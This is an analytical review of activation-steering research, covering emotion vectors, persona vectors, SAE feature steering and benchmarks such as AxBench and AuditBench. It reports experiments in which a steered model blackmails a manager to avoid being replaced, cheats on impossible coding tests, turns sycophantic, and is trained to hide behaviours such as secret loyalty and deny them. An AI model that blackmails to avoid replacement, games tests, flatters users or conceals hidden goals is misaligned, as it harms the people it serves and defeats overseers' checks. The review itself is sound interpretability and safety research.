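"The Assistant Axis" describes activation addition, CAA and Andy Arditi's study of refusal in its related work section, and states that activation capping adapts this earlier steering work. It cites representation engineering among several sources for the idea that models represent concepts as directions, but does not mention it when discussing steering. Yet in their representation engineering work, Zou's team had already tried a conditional rule in 2023 that pushed each activation further in whichever direction it leaned. Capping instead holds activations within a range, but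 in both methods the size or direction of the push depends on the activation.

Anthropic adapted the Assistant Axis from outside research, partly through its own work on persona vectors. The map of characters and the capping rule are new. The announcement names both training programmes but, as with Golden Gate Claude, none of the steering research that the paper cites.

Other researchers have since taken up capping. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) credits Turner's team and the CAA researchers for adding vectors, and Lu's team for capping. It distinguishes a cap, which stops an activation from going too high, from a floor, which stops it from going too low. Lu's team had used one name for both, but in this paper's terms they had used a floor.

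### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic staff did the emotion study using the company's own model. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels each one. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all.

The team then recorded the residual stream as the model read each story and averaged it over the tokens, starting at the 50th, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for emotion $e$ is the average over its own stories minus the average over all the emotions:

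$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}$$

Here the researchers contrast "sad" with emotional stories in general rather than with "happy", which removes whatever all the stories have in common. Things unrelated to emotion still affected the readings. To reduce these effects, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main directions in which those varied, and removed these directions from every emotion vector. The main findings also hold without this step.

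One test shows that the vectors respond to the meaning of a text as well as its words. A user writes that they feel great and have just taken some Tylenol, and asks for more. The "terrified" vector is more active in the later layers when the dose is 8,000 milligrams than when it is 1,000, although the rest of the cheerful message is the same.

### Steering Claude's choices

In the first steering experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 which activity it preferred in pairs drawn from a set of 64, such as proofreading a text or helping someone defraud the elderly. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered the model while it read half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the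 size of the shift had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences without steering.

Two further experiments tested for misbehaviour. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair. In the other, it has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. One such task is to write a program that adds up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail in one version of the first scenario and how often it cheated on the list task. At a steering strength of 0.05, the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation.

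| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

These are single scenarios, but the pattern was similar across seven impossible coding tasks. Cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In the published example of a steered model cheating, the model's text shows no sign of desperation, so someone reading only the text would have missed the cause.

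The team had to run the blackmail experiment on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The result therefore shows that the vectors can cause blackmail, but not how likely the released model is to blackmail anyone.

Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail rarer, so the effects did not simply depend on whether an emotion was positive or negative. A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot of anger made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Making the model less nervous also increased blackmail, apparently because it had fewer moral reservations.

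Steering towards the pleasant emotions "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it harsher. In one example, a user claimed to paint disasters before they happened. Sonnet normally suggested, politely, that this was coincidence, but with the "loving" vector added, it told the user not to fear their gift.

### The emotion experiments of 2023 and 2026

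In its 2023 paper on representation engineering, Zou's team had already found emotion directions in a chatbot and used them to steer it.

| | Representation engineering (2023) | Emotion study (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 Chat (13 billion parameters) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Emotions | 6 | 171 |
| Texts behind the vectors | More than 1,200 scenarios by GPT-4 | About 205,000 stories by the model itself |
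| Calculation | Principal component analysis on pairs | Difference in means |
| Behaviour changed by steering | Tone, compliance with harmful requests | Preferences, blackmail, cheating, sycophancy |

Anthropic's team repeated the core of the earlier work, finding that a model represents different emotions along different directions and that adding one of these directions changes what the model does as well as how it sounds. It also tested its vectors on short scenarios meant to evoke an emotion without naming it. Zou's team had made its vectors from texts designed the same way. The happiness vector of 2023 may have made Llama 2 more compliant because cheerfulness comes with eagerness to please. Sonnet 4.5 becomes more sycophantic when it becomes happier or more loving, which is consistent with that explanation.

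Sofroniew and colleagues extended the earlier work substantially. They showed that the vectors follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, not a lasting mood. They found that the model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from those of the other participant in the conversation, and that it uses the same representations for users, fictional characters and Claude. They also found that chatbot training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active in Sonnet 4.5, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. Like Zou's team, they do not claim that the model feels anything.

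The emotion vectors paper begins its survey of earlier research on emotion in language models with representation engineering. It describes a "brief investigation" in which Zou's team identified directions for several emotions and showed that steering with them could change behaviour, for example refusal rates. "Brief" is fair, since emotion was one topic among many in a long paper, but "adjusting refusal rates" understates a change from no compliance to complete compliance.

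The survey also credits more recent work by several other groups. Wu and colleagues had used SAEs to show that emotions in a model are organised by pleasantness and intensity, the two dimensions psychologists use for human feelings, and Sofroniew's team found the same. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced emotional expression to particular neurons and attention heads, and Sofroniew's team praises its depth. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) used steering to rewrite sentences in a chosen emotion, turning a bland remark about waiting in line into one that began "Are you kidding me?!" The method worked well for sadness, anger and fear, even in languages with little training text, but less consistently for envy and excitement.

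### Verdict on emotion vectors: an adopted method

Anthropic took the emotion study's method from outside work. The vectors are differences in means with a small clean-up step, and the team steers by adding them to the model's activations. In their survey of earlier work, the researchers describe activation addition's contrast between "Love" and "Hate", mention CAA's larger datasets, and write that they apply similar methods to emotions. They also call the averaging step a standard way of finding directions. They cite this work only as background and name no earlier study when explaining the extraction, but the methods are closely alike, and the researchers acknowledge the similarity.

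The choice of emotion as a subject is harder to trace. According to the paper's list of contributions, William Saunders, Lindsey and Isaac Kauvar carried out their own preliminary investigations, Julius Tarng made early attempts at steering with emotion vectors, and Wes Gurnee explored SAE features related to emotion. Nothing in the list indicates that the 2023 experiments prompted the project, and emotion is an obvious thing to look for in a chatbot that sounds enthusiastic or upset.

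Lindsey, who had run the steering for Golden Gate Claude, supervised the project, helped write the software that computes the vectors, and did the steering in the blackmail, cheating and sycophancy experiments. Runjin Chen, who worked on the persona-vectors paper, also contributed. Lindsey's team had relied on SAE features to steer Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, but now used the outside method as its main one.

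### Vectors that change with the character

Most of these methods assume that a trait has the same direction whichever character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives evidence against this. The researchers computed trait vectors in the usual way, with the model as its default assistant, and again after prompting it to adopt other personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed materially with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits. Vectors that differed more also differed in how they steered the model and how well they detected the trait.

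This is a problem for both contrastive activation addition and Anthropic's persona vectors. A developer who computes an "evil" vector on a well-behaved assistant and uses it to monitor the model may find that it works worst once the model has taken on another character, which is when the developer needs it most. Anthropic's automated extraction does not help, because it improves how researchers collect the examples without changing the assumption.

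Refusal seems to have the same weakness. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, a workshop paper from the same conference, Zhong (2026) argues that a chatbot computes whether to refuse in earlier layers, but that late layers control whether it actually does so, depending on the persona. Arditi's 2024 study leaves this out by treating refusal as a single isolated direction.

Some things stay the same across characters, however. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's activations, which of two tasks it would choose. A classifier trained on the helpful assistant also predicted the choices of very different personas, including an evil one whose preferences ran opposite to the assistant's. The paper also reports that steering along the classifier's direction changed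 the choices of Google's Gemma 3. One possible explanation is that every character needs a general representation of what it would pick, while assertiveness may be quite different behaviour in a pirate and in a consultant.

This problem probably affects the emotion vectors less than trait vectors, because Anthropic computed the emotion vectors from stories about many characters and found that the model reuses them across speakers. The Assistant Axis is a mixed case because it draws on hundreds of characters but reduces them to one average. Capping might make other vectors more reliable, since it keeps the model close to the character researchers usually use to compute them.

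## Whether feature steering improves on simple steering vectors

Anthropic became known for steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but in its 2026 emotion study it steered Claude with differences in means. This raises the question of what SAE features add to methods developed outside the labs. They might change a model's behaviour more effectively, or they might reveal things in a model that nobody thought to look for. The labs would deserve credit for a different contribution in each case.

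### Anthropic's study of social bias

Anthropic's small comparison on seven concepts in May 2024 was too informal to show which method steers better. Its first systematic test of feature steering, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), followed in October. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias and political ideology that they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, and steered with each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They tested the model's knowledge with MMLU and a set of questions about medical research to see whether steering damaged it. They measured nine kinds of social bias with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), and political leanings with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

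For all 29 features, accuracy on the knowledge tests held up fairly well between −5 and 5, a range the researchers call a "sweet spot", and fell sharply outside it. Within this range, steering often had the expected effect. Raising the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Two features, one for neutrality and one for balancing several perspectives, reduced bias in all nine BBQ categories.

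Steering also had effects one would not expect from the features' labels. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9%. Turning up "gender bias awareness" raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. The researchers point out that a label describes the texts on which a feature is active, which may not show what turning it up does. They conclude that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

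The study did not compare features with steering vectors. Anthropic explains that steering vectors require hand-labelled examples, but it already had suitable ones. The political questions came from the collection of model-written tests that had supplied most of the examples for contrastive activation addition (CAA), and Meg Tong co-wrote both the CAA paper and the bias study. In a small experiment, the researchers found that rewording the prompt changed the model's answers about as precisely as feature steering did.

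### The same experiments with open tools

Nobody outside Anthropic can examine the insides of Claude 3 Sonnet, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeats Anthropic's basic experiments on Llama 3.1, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The basic results held. One feature was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up made the model continue "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

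Other features did not match their labels. One labeled "references to coffee" was also active on the start of the word "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". The effect of steering also depended heavily on the layer. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output, and steering in late layers did little.

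Ronge and colleagues also criticise the evidence for the sweet spot. High scores on a knowledge test show only that steering did no damage, and steering a feature with no effect would also leave scores high. The criticism of the knowledge tests is fair, but Anthropic's results on abortion show that at least some features had large effects within the sweet spot.

The replication uses few examples, though the researchers argue that even a few obvious failures are worrying in a tool meant for safety. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about a thousand times as many features as each of theirs, and a small dictionary may be more likely to mix coffee with coffins. The researchers also did not test whether a simple steering vector for coffee would have been more reliable.

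### AxBench

In January 2025, researchers at Stanford University published the comparison that Anthropic had left out. Their benchmark, *AxBench*, pairs each of its concepts with an SAE feature whose automatic label describes it. A model receives an ordinary request, such as for advice on a day out, and has to answer it while bringing in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A second model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and writing fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

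$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a model that talks about the bridge but ignores the request gets no credit. The table gives averages over the two Gemma 2 models in the benchmark.

| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that trains an edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
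| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained on examples) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| LAT, the reading method of representation engineering | 0.127 |

The difference in means, the calculation behind CAA and persona vectors, steered better than the SAE features, but both did badly. ReFT-r1, the Stanford team's own method, also steers with a single direction and scored more than twice as high as the difference in means. The simple methods therefore did badly mainly because they found poor directions.

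The comparison partly favoured SAEs because every concept had a matching feature, whereas in ordinary use a developer might find no feature for the behaviour they want. But the difference in means had an advantage too, because the researchers computed it from texts written to show each concept. The SAE feature came with only an automatic label, which might be wrong.

### Choosing better features

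Anthropic had warned that the texts that activate a feature do not reliably predict its effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) addresses this problem with a way of choosing features. It distinguishes input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which mainly influence the words it writes.

For example, one feature in Gemma 2 was highly active on the word "primary", but turning it up strongly made the model write "school school school". Another, for "hair", was not active on that word in the input, but turning it up to the right strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

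To find output features, the researchers list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes most. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up. If $p$ is the probability of whichever listed token now ranks highest, $r$ is its rank among all the tokens the model could write next, and $|V|$ is the number of those tokens, they calculate

$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

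If the "hair" feature raises the probability that the next token is "hair" from almost 0 to 0.8, the feature's score is about 0.8. The test takes very little computation and needs no examples of the concept.

The team then repeated the SAE part of *AxBench* on the larger Gemma 2 model and removed every feature with a score below 0.1. The table compares the team's results with those the Stanford researchers published.

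| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (published) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (published) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means (published) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features (published) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with a filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold and conclude that SAEs can compete with methods that need labelled examples. But the table shows that at layer 31, about three-quarters of the improvement came from rerunning the test. Their suggested explanations are that they drew different instructions or that the judging model is unstable. They did not rerun the difference in means, whose score might also have risen. The filter also removed the concepts whose features worked poorly, while the published scores for the other methods cover all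 the concepts. The result is good evidence that the filter identifies useful features, but not that these features steer better than a simple vector for the same concepts.

Their score is higher for features that promote particular words, which probably suits a concept like hair better than sycophancy or inner conflict. Features in the middle layers scored low as both input and output features, yet Anthropic chose the middle layer of Sonnet because it expected to find abstract concepts there.

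Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the features' poor steering results on their labels. They relabelled Gemma 2's features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts by topic. A feature active mostly on posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They kept the 50 best matches on each site and tuned the steering strength for each feature. On several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had in the Stanford study.

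Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose with the simpler labels. The two researchers call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product. They also chose labels to fit the features, whereas a developer who wants to change a behaviour has to start with the behaviour.

In other recent work, researchers combine the outside methods with SAEs:

- *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes choosing features by comparing their average activity on examples with and without a property, which amounts to a difference in means inside the dictionary. Suppressing one Chinese-language feature stopped a model from slipping into Chinese in an English reply.
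- *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) starts from a classifier trained on contrasting examples and uses the SAE's decoder to turn its direction into a steering vector.
- *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour are often not the best ones to steer with. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a classifier for the behaviour steer about equally well, so the method also includes related features.

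The gains from the SAE itself can be small. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports tests on a six-level classification of learning tasks, from remembering to creating. On "understand", CAA scored 0.752, an optimised vector without sparse features scored 0.907, and the sparse version scored 0.950. About four-fifths of the improvement over CAA therefore came without the SAE.

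The clearest result in favour of features concerns step-by-step reasoning. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a simple steering vector as the difference in means between school maths prompts that asked a model to reason and those that asked for a direct answer. Steering with an SAE feature improved the answers more than this vector did in every model tested. The vector also transferred poorly to other kinds of reasoning, perhaps because it had picked up details of the maths problems.

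### Steering Gemini

Alexander Turner, who had led the work on activation addition, later tested steering on Google's commercial Gemini models while at Google DeepMind. CAA had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early results suggested that it did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. Turner and Mark Kurzeja therefore used BiDPO, which trains a vector to make right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. They trained the vector on 256 questions from TruthfulQA.

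On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy on held-out questions by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only 4 points, while LoRA raised it by 17.8. After Google updated the model, the vector raised accuracy by 17.6 points, from 75% to 92.6%, but the long prompt reached 95% and LoRA did at least as well. The new model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt.

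The pair also found mistakes in their evidence. An apparent improvement on a second truthfulness test came from a labelling error that had swapped the right and wrong answers. They ended the project, and Turner called the result "largely negative". He credited Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had doubted that steering would beat the alternatives, with predicting the outcome better than he had.

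The Gemini experiment did not involve SAEs, but it affects how to read the other comparisons, since a company that can prompt or fine-tune its own model has little reason to adopt a steering method merely because it beats another. More recent work has not clearly closed the gap. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that scores vary more with steering vectors than with prompts, and leaves open whether vectors can ever become as consistent. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) tries to make steering imitate the effects of prompting.

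So far, features have not proved generally better than simple steering vectors from outside research for controlling a model. Anthropic's own return to differences in means is consistent with this. Anthropic and OpenAI did show that features can steer very large commercial models, which outside researchers could not have done. Much of the work on making features competitive came from universities, including the Technion in Israel and the Technical University of Denmark.

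### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge or detecting whether a text mentions dogs. They think SAEs do better when researchers are trying to find the concept, for example what makes people click on a headline.

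One of their examples comes from research by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, who used a close relative of SAEs. A model had written a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had to rhyme it. Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, so the model had probably planned its rhyme. Researchers who had prepared vectors only for concepts they expected would have had to guess "rabbit" beforehand to detect this plan.

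An unreliable feature also does less harm in this kind of work, because researchers can check the concept it suggests by other means. If they think a certain theme makes headlines popular, they can count the headlines that contain it and ignore the feature from then on. But when they steer with an unreliable feature, it directly affects what the model writes.

The argument fits the labs' best examples, Anthropic's inner conflict feature and OpenAI's toxic persona feature. Each team found its feature by checking which features were active, or had become more active, not by writing examples of a concept.

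Researchers at Google DeepMind came to a more cautious view in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests, including ones disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks. A simple classifier on the model's activations was nearly perfect, while classifiers restricted to a few SAE features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Partly for this reason, the team moved most of its effort away from SAE research. But it had used its SAEs to discover that harmful and harmless examples in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in brackets. The team still expects SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling failures.

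Simpler tools may be able to do some of this work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results without SAEs when they looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may differ from that data, but the result is a good reason not to treat a missing feature as evidence that a model lacks a concept.

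The best controlled test of discovery is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly from the Anthropic Fellows programme and Anthropic. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model with the help of one extra tool and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

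| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Steering with an honesty vector | 22.3% |
| Having a second model write many varied text openings for the target to complete | 58.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model. A steering vector built from openings that tend to draw out confessions was among the best tools that used a model's activations, and it beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They cite activation addition and CAA when explaining how they made their steering vectors.

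The test's setup was not very favourable to SAEs, because the agent saw only the most active features on 50 general prompts, with no comparison to the model before its training. The result shows that giving an investigator a list of active features is not enough. It does not show that OpenAI's approach would fail here, since OpenAI found its persona features by comparing the model before and after training.

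The honesty vector's poor result also depended on how the researchers made it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later tested an honesty vector on the same benchmark, building it from new contrasting examples and adjusting how strongly it acted on each activation. On models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and then been trained not to confess, the new vector raised the success rate to between 83% and 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% for conversation without steering. These models are the easier ones to investigate, and the best text-based tool had done about as well on them.

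A vector for honesty can therefore help uncover behaviour that nobody has named, by making the model more likely to reveal it. This weakens the labs' claim that discovery needs features, because honesty is a known concept that anyone can illustrate with examples. The labs' main addition to the outside methods is that a feature comes with the texts that activate it, which can suggest an explanation when researchers know that something is wrong but not what. Anthropic and OpenAI have good individual examples of this, but nobody has yet shown in a controlled test that features lead researchers to such explanations more often than simpler methods.
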